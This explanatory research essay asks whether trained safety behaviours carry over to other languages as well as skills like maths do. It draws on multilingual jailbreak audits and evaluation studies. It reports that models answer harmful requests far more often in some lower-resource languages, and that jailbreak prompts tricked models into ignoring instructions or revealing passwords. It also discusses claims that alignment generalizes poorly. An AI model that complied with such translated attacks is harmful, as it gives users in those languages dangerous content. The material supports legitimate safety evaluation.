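# Do alignment behaviours carry over to other languages as well as capabilities do?

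## The claim, and why other languages can test it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. AI companies train these models further to turn them into assistants. Most of that training is in English, but people use the assistants in a hundred or more languages. Cross-lingual transfer is the effect of training in one language on behaviour in another. It can involve capabilities, which are what a model is able to do, such as solving a maths problem or recalling a fact. It can also involve alignment behaviours, which are the ways developers train a model to behave. The ones at issue here are refusing harmful requests, being honest, resisting sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy) and keeping a stable persona, which is the character a model presents through its tone and the values it expresses.

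If a model's capabilities carry over to Swahili but its alignment behaviours do not, Swahili speakers get a competent assistant with weaker safeguards. Comparing how well the two carry over also bears on a dispute in AI safety about what happens to a system's good conduct when its abilities extend to new situations.

### The dispute

A trained system generalizes when what it learned keeps working in situations its training did not cover. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that once capabilities start to generalize very well, "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Soares expects that some AI system will eventually master fields such as physics and bioengineering without explicit training for its most skilled feats, a transition he calls the "sharp left turn". He predicts that the good conduct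 its developers saw in training will then turn out to be shallow. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, but their descendants became generally intelligent and invented condoms, which prevent the reproduction that selection had favoured.

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argued in 2024 that alignment should instead generalize further than capabilities, because judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about.

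Nobody can run the sharp left turn as an experiment. A change of language is a far smaller step, but experimenters can repeat it as often as they like. Translating a request for bomb-making instructions from English into Yoruba moves the wording away from what the assistant training covered, but leaves the content and the right response unchanged. Experimenters can check separately whether the model understands Yoruba. Soares named in advance some evidence that would not reassure him. He wrote that a model's learning to answer moral questions as well as other questions is little evidence either way about how hard alignment is, and that he expects scores on such tests to improve before the trouble starts.

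### How a model gets its abilities and its conduct

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web, and picks up grammar, facts and some reasoning skill in every language the collection covers well. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant.

The model InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its earlier GPT-3, shows the steps clearly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how about 40 contractors supplied the human judgment. The contractors first wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning. For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several answers from best to worst, and a separate network, the reward model, learned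 to give each answer a score that matched the rankings. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, its training pushed down the quantity

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where r is the score and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers to 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored them. An algorithm then shifted the model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the supervised version.

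Many developers now train on preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It uses the same pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the model's starting point. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a small Arabic–English assistant, with four billion parameters, that was trained on about 2.94 million instruction–response pairs and then, through DPO, on about 195,000 preference pairs.

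Post-training teaches skills as well as conduct. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) classifies 36% of the samples in Tulu, a widely used open dataset for supervised fine-tuning, as maths and 15% as coding. Comparing capability with alignment is therefore not simply comparing pretraining with post-training.

### English and the other languages

InstructGPT's data was over 96% English by an automatic count, and the true share may have been 99% or more, because the language classifier made errors. Open datasets have stayed close to that level. Djuhera and colleagues found that Tulu was 95% English and SmolTalk 99%. Leading companies mostly keep their post-training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how well these figures apply to the best-known assistants. However, *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training pipelines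 in general as predominantly English-centric.

One reason is that people have to write or rank good examples, and OpenAI's contractors were mainly English speakers. Another is that existing material is disproportionately in English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English accounts for 57.4% of the data by volume on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share datasets, although only 18.5% of the world's people speak it. For Arabic, the figures are 0.2% of the data and 4.1% of people. *Pragyaan* (2025), on post-training data for Indian languages, lists three ways to produce data in other languages: translating English datasets, filling in templates and writing new examples by hand.

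Pretraining data is less lopsided, but still very uneven. Companies rarely publish their mixtures, so researchers estimate a language's share from its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages with a lot of training text are called high-resource, and those with little are called low-resource. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) sets the cutoffs at 1% and 0.1% of the archive. By that rule, German, Chinese and Japanese are high-resource; Arabic, Korean and Hindi are medium; and Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba are low.

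These labels are rough. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, puts English at 41.06% of Common Crawl, German at 5.98%, Korean at 0.84%, Nepali at 0.053% and Fijian at about 0.0001%. Yet it places Korean and Arabic in its top tier, because every major AI company gives those languages dedicated post-training. It places Nepali in its middle tier, though a cut-off at 0.1% would make Nepali low-resource. Across languages, translation quality in the test had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the Common Crawl share, so the share predicts ability fairly well. But a language's tier can reflect how much post-training it received as well as how much text exists, which matters a good deal for a test of generalization.

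### The InstructGPT puzzle

Ouyang and colleagues were struck that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, given how little non-English data they had used. In one example, InstructGPT was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, and it wrote the story, whereas GPT-3 continued the text with more story requests. They took this as a sign that alignment methods could, in some cases, produce the desired behaviour on inputs that humans had not supervised. This was weak evidence, because they picked the prompts by hand and did not measure how often the model succeeded. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to an instruction in another language.

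Jan Leike, who co-led the project, later wrote on Twitter that nobody at OpenAI knew why this happened and that he wished someone would work it out. In the forum discussion that followed, the researcher Quintin Pope guessed that a language model does much of its processing in language-neutral circuits (groups of connected parts that together carry out a computation). Pope suggested that training on human feedback mostly changes these circuits, while language-specific ones continue to translate into and out of them. Another participant asked whether anyone had established that such training acts on the language-neutral circuits, but nobody in the thread had an answer at the time.

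Others thought there was little to explain. They said that a model that already understands German from pretraining would naturally generalise from following instructions in English to following instructions in any language it understands. One participant objected that some encodings of an instruction would surely defeat the model, and asked why learning the English encoding should help with the German one. The objector accepted the answer that the model was already competent in German. A different commenter pointed out that expecting something is not the same as understanding it, since people in 10,000 BC expected lightning to start fires without knowing why.

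Both sides have a point, but the reply about competence is more useful here because it leads to a prediction that when a model understands a language well, it should also behave as it was trained to in that language. Soares's claim suggests nearly the opposite.

Controlled experiments soon confirmed the basic observation. In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (2024), models tuned only on English instructions gave comprehensible, helpful answers in other languages, provided that the English dataset was large enough and the researchers chose the training settings with other languages in mind. The main weakness was factual accuracy. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024), replacing just 40 English examples with examples in other languages significantly improved instruction-following in those languages.

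Preference training behaved similarly. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) reports gains in languages that were absent from the preference data, though training on multilingual data still worked better than training on English alone. The closest thing to a test of Pope's guess is *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024). In that study, DPO on English examples also made models less toxic in other languages, and the researchers traced this to multilingual neurons involved in toxic output. This supports Pope's guess, but most of the internal analysis used one small model with 1.3 billion parameters. The toxicity scorer also covered only high- and mid-resource languages, so the experiment could not test low-resource languages, where transfer is most in doubt.

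### Looking inside: activations and directions

This kind of work depends on reading a model's internal state. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that together define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which one feature varies, such as how strongly the model represents the request as harmful.

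Aziz and colleagues use the standard recipe for finding one. They run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model and record the activations at the last token (the last piece of text) of each prompt, at a chosen layer. They average each set, which gives two points, μ(harmful) and μ(harmless), and take the difference, scaled to length 1:

v = ( μ(harmful) − μ(harmless) ) / ‖ μ(harmful) − μ(harmless) ‖.

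The harmfulness score of a new prompt with activations h is the dot product h · v, which measures how far the prompt lies along the harmfulness direction v. Researchers can compute v from English prompts and apply it to Swahili ones to test whether the scores still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They can also add v to the activations, or remove it, and check whether refusals change. Separating the prompts shows that the model contains the information, but only the second experiment can show that the direction affects behaviour.

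### Four possible outcomes

A system's ability and conduct can fail independently. In *2-D Robustness*, Vlad Mikulik (2019) proposed treating them as separate axes when a system leaves its training conditions. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey gave early demonstrations in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with agents that kept their skills in new conditions but pursued the wrong objective. In the best-known case, an agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end.

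Suppose a model whose post-training was mostly in English receives a harmful request in the target language (the language under test). The two axes give four possible outcomes.

| | Conduct kept | Conduct lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability kept** | The model understands the request and refuses it, as in English. | The model understands the request and helps with it. |
| **Ability lost** | The model understands little but still refuses, perhaps because it recognizes a few alarming words. | The model understands little and does not refuse. Its reply may be harmful or merely useless. |

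Soares's claim predicts the top right cell, where ability carries over but conduct does not. The competence reply to Leike predicts the top left, where both do. The bottom row provides little evidence for either view, because when a model cannot read a request, we learn little about whether its conduct generalizes.

Aziz and colleagues provide partial evidence for the top right cell. They report that three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource group, so they had not simply begun to refuse or accept everything. These figures alone do not prove that ability survived, because a reply that is not a refusal may still be a bad one.

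The opposite mistake is to count a model's failure to understand a harmful request as safe behaviour. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) directly checks whether models understood such requests. Four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify the goal of 99.2% of the requests in English, but of only 10.0–48.4% across four lower-resource languages. Their average harmful-answer rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully) fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages. But on requests that the models understood in the lower-resource languages, the rate was close to that for the same requests in English, 71.0% against 67.9%. On requests they failed to understand, it dropped from 63.8% to 53.7%. These are associations, and the models already answered most of the harmful requests harmfully in English, so they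 had little safe behaviour to lose. Still, the results suggest that the apparent gain in safety came mostly from lost ability, which the harmful-answer rate alone would not show.

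## How to measure whether a behaviour carries over to another language

Researchers test transfer in two ways. The first is to train a model further in English only and score it in other languages before and after. The second is to audit a released model, which means scoring it in several languages without knowing which of them its developer used in training.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, first audited openly available reasoning models. Models trained by reinforcement learning seemed to do better in other languages than models trained to imitate worked solutions. But the models also differed in their starting points, data and training recipes, so the audit could not isolate the cause. Yang and colleagues then trained several starting models on the same 1,000 English maths problems under fixed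 settings. Any difference between a model's Swahili scores before and after training had to come from that training or from chance.

Controlled training has limits too. Researchers outside the big companies can usually afford only small models and small datasets. The main model in this study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has about seven billion parameters. Its developer had already post-trained it, so "English-only" describes only the last step of its training.

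An audit covers the systems people use, but a bad result is more informative about transfer than a good one. If a model understands Korean but behaves worse in it than in English, its good conduct did not fully carry over, whatever the training mix was. If it behaves well in Korean, that may be because of transfer from English or safety training in Korean. Good conduct in a very low-resource language is better evidence of transfer, because developers seldom do safety training in such languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes safety training outside English as rare and limited to a handful of high-resource languages. The brief also advises auditors to test the model and the finished product separately. Products often add a filter that screens requests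 and replies, so a failure in Thai could come from the model, the filter or both.

### Three measures that can disagree

Let S be a model's score in one language, as a share between 0 and 1. It could be the share of maths problems solved or of harmful requests refused. Retention compares the scores in the target and source languages:

retention = S(target) / S(source).

The error multiple compares the failures:

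error multiple = (1 − S(target)) / (1 − S(source)).

The transfer ratio compares what training added in each language, so it needs scores from before and after:

transfer ratio = (S_after(target) − S_before(target)) / (S_after(source) − S_before(source)).

For all three measures, a value of 1 means the model did as well in the target language as in the source language. If it did worse in the target language, retention and the transfer ratio fall below 1, and the error multiple rises above 1.

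In an invented example, a model solves 90% of maths problems in English and 81% in the target language. It refuses 99% of harmful requests in English and 95% in the target language.

| Invented example | English | Target | Retention | Error multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 90% | 81% | 0.90 | 1.9 |
| Refusal | 99% | 95% | 0.96 | 5 |

Refusal carries over better than maths when measured by retention, but worse when measured by the error multiple, because maths failures roughly double while harmful answers increase fivefold. The choice of measure can therefore decide the answer. Retention suits a user who wants sums done, and the error multiple suits someone worried about how often a safeguard fails.

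Retention and the error multiple disagree because the two English scores differ. When refusal is closer to 100% in English than maths is, retention tends to make refusal look better and the error multiple tends to make maths look better. One remedy is to pick a maths test on which the model's English score about matches its English refusal score. The two measures then rank the behaviours in the same order.

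Variants of the transfer ratio give results that conflict just as badly. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, English-only training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 74.8% to 79.2% in English, and from 48.5% to 51.7% on average in ten other languages. These gains of 4.4 and 3.2 points give a transfer ratio of 0.73, although a second table in the paper lists it as 0.84. Yang and colleagues prefer an index that first divides each gain by the starting score. It comes to 1.16, which looks like more than complete transfer, because a small gain on a low starting score counts as a large relative improvement. When they instead divided each gain by the room left for improvement, the result was 0.40. Retention stayed at 0.65, and the error multiple rose from 2.0 to 2.3. Yang and colleagues advise reading their index alongside the plain scores.

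A transfer ratio can also mislead when the behaviour barely improves in English, because dividing by a tiny gain can produce almost any number. None of these measures distinguishes a model that refuses harmful requests from one that refuses everything, so a refusal score should be reported with how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### Faulty translations and scores near the limits

Most multilingual tests are translated from English, and a bad translation can lower a model's score just as weakness in the language can. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found an example in MGSM, a widely used set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. At first, GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but only 80.0% in French. The French score was suspicious because GPT-5 scored 95.2% in Swahili, which has far less training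 text, and most other models also did poorly in French.

Part of the problem was the scoring program, which read the French number 2.000 (two thousand) as 2. Allowing for French number formats raised GPT-5's score by 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. Some translations had changed the problem. For example, one English question asked how many girls were not in the Girl Scouts, but the German version asked how many were. After these fixes, the gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 45.2% to 91.2% in Bengali, largely because the original program could not read Bengali numerals.

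The repairs may have removed a little real difficulty along with the mistakes, because Peter and colleagues mainly looked for errors in questions that most strong models got wrong, and they revised questions until models could solve them. The fix to the number format doesn't have this problem, and it accounts for more than half of the French improvement. Some weaker models still had a clear gap between languages after the repairs. GPT OSS 20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, solved 99.6% of the problems in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

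With the repaired scores, GPT-5 was near the ceiling, failing one problem in English and four in French. That difference of three questions gave it a retention of 0.99 but an error multiple of 4. Retention also becomes unstable when the English score is close to zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that can't read the questions will still get about 25% right by guessing, so its retention may look fairly good unless the experimenter subtracts the chance score first.

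Safety tests have the same translation problems. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in ten languages on MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts meant to be harmful. They ran the models at various randomness settings, for 61 configurations in all, and collected 1.9 million replies. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked 945 of the translations and found notable problems or worse in 106. One translation changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car", which gives a model no reason to refuse.

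To separate a bad prompt from a bad model, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. They modelled the probability of a safe reply as

P(safe) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] ),

where σ again converts a number into a probability. The first bracket describes the model: θ is its general safety and δ is its adjustment for the language. The second describes the difficulty: β belongs to the prompt, γ to the language and τ to that prompt in that language. The factor α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A large τ marks a prompt that is unusually hard to answer safely in one language, after allowing for everything else, and so helps to locate faulty items.

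Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but six of the 50 most extreme cases were severe mistranslations. In MGSM, by contrast, bad translations shifted the average, because the strongest models had few other failures.

Because this method uses σ, it compares changes in odds. In the invented example, refusal's fall from 99% to 95% divides the odds of success by 5.2, while the fall from 90% to 81% divides them by 2.1. Refusal therefore lost more by this method, as it did by the error multiple.

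Writing prompts from scratch in each language avoids bad translations. The Frontier Model Forum favours this, partly because translated tests can miss harms that have no English counterpart. If a model saw the English version of a translated test in training, its scores on the translation may be too high as well. But a prompt written from scratch in Telugu has no exact English equivalent, so researchers can't compare a model's answers to the same question in both languages.

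### The joint exercise of nine governments' institutes and offices

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the best public record of how these faults combine. It reports work by AI safety institutes and government offices in Singapore, which led the project, and in Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

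The exercise audited two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English and nine other languages. The participants used human and machine translation to produce more than 6,000 translated prompts from three existing test sets, and native speakers checked the translations. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The jailbreaking prompts were designed to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, for example by revealing a password. A third model labelled each reply as acceptable (safe and relevant) or not, and as a refusal or not. Human reviewers then checked the labels and overrode any they disagreed with.

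Vij and colleagues found that, on average, 85.1% of one unnamed model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of another's. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but every language stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English result. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, especially outside English. On privacy, however, English scored below the best other language, by about 8% for one model and about 14% for the other.

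The chapters on individual languages vary in what they report, but they give a more detailed picture.

| Language | Judge and humans disagreed | Safety compared with English | Problems with replies or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Jailbreaks succeeded 63.7% of the time against 26.3% for one model, and 33% against 23% for the other | On one test set, 62% of replies were in English |
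| Telugu | 15.0% | Inconsistent, and safer on some prompts | Over 75% of one model's replies were in English |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Weaker for both models | Some replies in English |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 21 cases where only the English reply was acceptable | 35% of one model's replies were in English |
| French | 8.3% | Within about 1 point overall, but 8–10 points worse on jailbreaks | Some replies passed only because the model misunderstood |
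| Korean | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English | Four reviewers often disagreed |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | No significant difference | The models rarely replied fully in Cantonese |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | Weaker on jailbreaks, with the two models up to 31 points apart | Mixed languages and repeated prompts |
| Malay | 5% or less | Generally weaker | Replies drifted into Indonesian or English |

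These results are only indicative. The main figures come from a single run in each language. This is a particular weakness in low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues found that a model's replies to the same prompt varied more between attempts. Some languages also had only one reviewer. The testers put the system's instructions and the attack into the same message, which made it less clear which instruction the model should follow.

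It would also be a mistake to compare these figures with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose configurations gave harmful answers 2.3–28.1% of the time. The prompts, judges and definitions of a bad reply all differ. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates (here called harmful-answer rates) have this sort of flaw.

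### When the judge is also a model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the joint exercise, reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages. Human reviewers then found discrepancies, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. Without their review, the exercise could easily have reached a more favourable conclusion.

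The Japanese chapter shows how large the error could be. Reviewers found 81 of one model's 400 replies to the crime, privacy and intellectual-property prompts unacceptable. The judge passed 40 of those, and it never rejected a reply that the reviewers had accepted. For the other model, it passed 19 of the 30 unacceptable replies. Relying on the judge alone would have lowered the measured share of unacceptable replies from 20% to 10% for one model, and from 7.5% to under 3% for the other. Collecting more replies would not have corrected these figures, because every error lowered the measured share.

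Across the exercise, the judge and the reviewers disagreed most often over replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. The judge also missed many refusals. In Farsi, it detected them only when they came at the start of the reply, but Farsi replies often explain first and decline later. In French, the judge and the reviewers agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 97% of the time, but disagreed more often over what counted as a refusal.

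Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. Some Korean reviewers changed their verdicts on a second reading. The Japanese team notes that its reviewers could see which model had written each reply and what the judge had decided, which may have influenced them.

Other studies suggest the problem is widespread. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judge models the same content in different languages and found that their verdicts often changed, most of all in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training fixed this. A survey, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026), puts the average agreement in that study at about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The survey examined 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource work. In 23 of them, the researchers compared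 the judge with human or reference answers in at least one language, but some did so only in English, where the check was least needed. The survey also describes a study of GPT-4 as a judge in nine languages, which found a bias towards high scores, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts.

Newer judges can do much better on a simple question such as whether a reply is safe. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with two human evaluators on 300 replies in ten languages, and it agreed with them 93.2–96.6% of the time. But native speakers assessed only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali replies, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for other languages. Even an error rate of 3–7% is a problem when many of the tested models gave harmful answers less than 7% of the time.

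Scoring errors can therefore make alignment seem to carry over better, relative to capability, than it does. Mistranslated problems and misread numbers usually lower a maths score in the target language, while a lenient judge raises the safety score. The Frontier Model Forum advises researchers to validate the judge separately in every language, and to report results by language and type of harm, along with how often raters disagreed, instead of one overall score.

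### Replies that miss the question

A reply can also be in the wrong language, off the topic or meaningless, and experimenters have to decide how to count it. In the joint exercise, one model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. An English refusal of a Cantonese request still withholds the harmful content, so experimenters can reasonably count it as safe. An English reply is much weaker evidence that a persona carried over, because a persona test partly measures tone and manner. Yang and colleagues report the share of replies in the wrong language separately and judge maths by the final answer alone.

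Off-topic replies are harder to handle, because a safety test that counts every reply without harmful content as a success also passes gibberish. Several of the Telugu replies were labelled "harmless" because they had nothing to do with the prompt. One French prompt told the model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, and this counted as acceptable. The participants added a "not applicable" label during the exercise to catch some of these cases.

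A correct refusal can hide the same failure to understand the prompt. When asked in one Telugu prompt for private information about a named pupil, the model garbled the names of the pupil and the school before declining to share personal details, so it had refused without understanding who the request was about.

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 configurations of Grok, xAI's model family. Grok gave harmful answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. One possible explanation was that it had failed to understand the Bengali requests. A second model checked the replies for signs of incomprehension and found them in 2.2% of cases. Correcting for these changed the harmful-answer rates by less than one percentage point, so visible confusion does not explain the result. But the second model could only judge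 from the replies, and a brief refusal gives little sign of whether the request was understood.

A direct test of understanding, like the one in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gives stronger evidence. Tests of sycophancy need a similar control, because a model that accepts a user's false claim in Swahili may be sycophantic or may lack the relevant knowledge. Asking the same question first, without the user's opinion, helps distinguish these cases.

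## How well reasoning skill carries over

Maths is probably the easiest ability to compare across languages, because the answer is usually a number that a short program can mark, without a judge model that reads the language. Most controlled studies test about ten languages and use openly available models with one to 32 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the systems leading companies now sell.

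### What English-only training adds elsewhere

The largest of these studies comes from Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning that suits problems with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer i a reward Rᵢ. The training signal for that answer is

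Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R),

the amount by which it beat the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. If two answers out of eight are right, and a right answer earns 1, the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. (The version that Yang and colleagues used also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.) Nobody has to write a model solution or rank anything, so researchers can repeat the method cheaply in many languages.

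Dobler and colleagues trained nine models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families, each with at most eight billion parameters. They trained each model in separate runs in 11 languages, on 62 kinds of automatically generated puzzle, including arithmetic, mazes and syllogisms. A correct answer earned the main reward, plus a smaller bonus if the model had reasoned in a chosen language. The table shows the gains from the runs that rewarded reasoning in English, in percentage points averaged over the nine models. The test puzzles were new but of the same kinds used in training.

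| Tested in | Gain from training in English | Transfer ratio | Gain from training in the tested language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 1 | 25.9 |
| German | 22.9 | 0.88 | 26.4 |
| French | 21.8 | 0.84 | 25.6 |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 0.79 | 27.5 |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 0.88 | 30.7 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 0.73 | 31.2 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 0.67 | 32.2 |

Spanish, Russian and Japanese also fall between 0.79 and 0.88, so most of the gain carried over to every high-resource language. Bengali did as well as German, so low-resource languages don't all behave alike. The last column is a stricter test because it compares English training with training in the target language. English training produced 87% of the gain that German training did in German, but only 54% of the gain that Swahili training did in Swahili, where the models had more to gain.

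Transfer was at least as good on 30 kinds of puzzle that the models had not been trained on. English training added 9.1 points in English, 8.5–9.4 in the six high-resource languages, 7.0 in Telugu and 5.9 in Swahili.

These averages include some large losses, however. Training the already post-trained Qwen3-8B on the puzzles in a single language cut its scores on difficult maths by an average of 14.1 points in that language and 18.1 points in the others, while its scores on easy maths hardly changed. Training on English prompts mostly avoided these losses. Dobler and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

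Chance is a bigger problem in the smaller experiment by Yang and colleagues, which found an average transfer ratio of 0.73. English-only training raised scores by 4.4 points in English, and in the other languages by anywhere from 0.4 points (Chinese) to 6.2 (Japanese). The model answered each of the 500 test problems only once, so each score is uncertain by about two points, which makes the ratio for any single language close to meaningless.

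### Learning by trial and learning by imitation

The type of training seems to matter as well as its language. Reinforcement learning often transfers better than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the two on Qwen2.5-3B-Base, which had pretraining but no post-training. They trained it on maths in English and tested it on MGSM, the set of 250 school problems.

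| MGSM score | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.4% | 64.7% | 85.8% |
| German | 33.5% | 50.7% | 70.8% |
| Bengali | 1.2% | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Swahili | 7.3% | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| Average of ten languages | 31.8% | 45.2% | 62.7% |

Reinforcement learning beat imitation by 21.3 points in Bengali and by 17.5 on average. It made almost no difference in Swahili, which suggests that the model's Swahili was too weak for any reasoning skill to help.

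In this experiment, the transfer ratio for Bengali is 2.1 with reinforcement learning and 19 with imitation. The second ratio is so high because imitation added 25 points in Bengali and only 1.3 in English. Training in English is unlikely to have taught the model more about Bengali maths than about English maths. More likely, the model could already solve many of the Bengali problems but did not produce a usable answer. The scoring required the final answer in a marked box, and a raw text predictor may fail at that for reasons that have little to do with maths. Some of the measured gain in Bengali therefore probably comes from learning to give a usable answer rather than from better reasoning.

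Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had that habit. They used the same 1,000 English problems for both methods. Imitation raised the English score from 74.8% to 76.8% but lowered the average for Bengali, Swahili and Telugu from 27.4% to 22.1%. Reinforcement learning raised English to 79.2% and the three-language average to 29.5%. Reinforcement learning also did better in the study by Huang and colleagues, but its advantage here was much smaller, at 3.4 points over all 11 languages.

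It also does not hold everywhere. On MMath500, a harder test, the imitation model of Huang and colleagues beat the reinforcement-learning model by 5.1 points in German but lost to it by 36.1 in Japanese. With a second base model, SmolLM3-3B, the advantage in Bengali was 12.2 points.

One of their follow-up experiments suggests why imitation does worse. They trained a fresh copy of the model to imitate correct solutions written by a model that had been through reinforcement learning on German problems. The copy averaged 66.8% on MGSM, compared with 46.3% for ordinary imitation and 71.5% for reinforcement learning itself, so using solutions from a closely related model closed about four-fifths of the gap. The usual worked solutions come from elsewhere, and copying their unfamiliar style may disturb abilities that the model acquired in pretraining. The experiment can't fully separate the effect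 of familiar style from that of reinforcement learning, because the better solutions were themselves a product of reinforcement learning.

In one clear case, skill learned by imitation also carried over well to other languages. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) tested the s1 models, which other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5 models to imitate just 1,000 long English solutions. On MGSM, the 14-billion-parameter s1 scored 10.8 points higher than its starting model in English, 15.2 higher in Swahili and 8.8 higher in Telugu. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which learned from 800,000 English and Chinese samples, scored 22.4% in both Swahili and Telugu, far below s1's 55.6% and 59.6%. Yong and colleagues suspect that such heavy training made the model forget its weaker languages.

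The imitation model that Yang and colleagues built and s1 received different amounts of training. Unlike that model, s1 was also allowed to reason in English when answering a Swahili question.

### Which language does the reasoning happen in?

To solve a Swahili word problem, a model has to understand the Swahili, work towards a solution and state the answer. Reasoning models write out the middle step, often at length, but they don't have to write it in Swahili. The answer on a maths test is a number, so it doesn't need translating back. A model can therefore score highly in Swahili by reading the problem in Swahili and reasoning in English.

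When a model answers Swahili questions by reasoning in English, a correct answer is still useful to a Swahili speaker. But the model's score is evidence that it understands Swahili and can reason in English, and we can't tell from it whether the model can reason in Swahili. A user who reads only Swahili also can't check the steps.

The s1 models reasoned in English almost all the time. Their starting models replied in the language of the question, but training on 1,000 English examples changed that. In the four languages that Yong and colleagues examined closely, at least 92.5% of the sentences in s1's reasoning were purely English. Most of the rest quoted a phrase from the question and then interpreted it. On a Japanese problem about the fibre needed for a robe, the model quoted the clause about white fibre, worked out which earlier noun a pronoun referred to, and considered how a different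 wording would have changed the sum. The model seems to have understood the Japanese as it reasoned in English, rather than just translating the question at the start.

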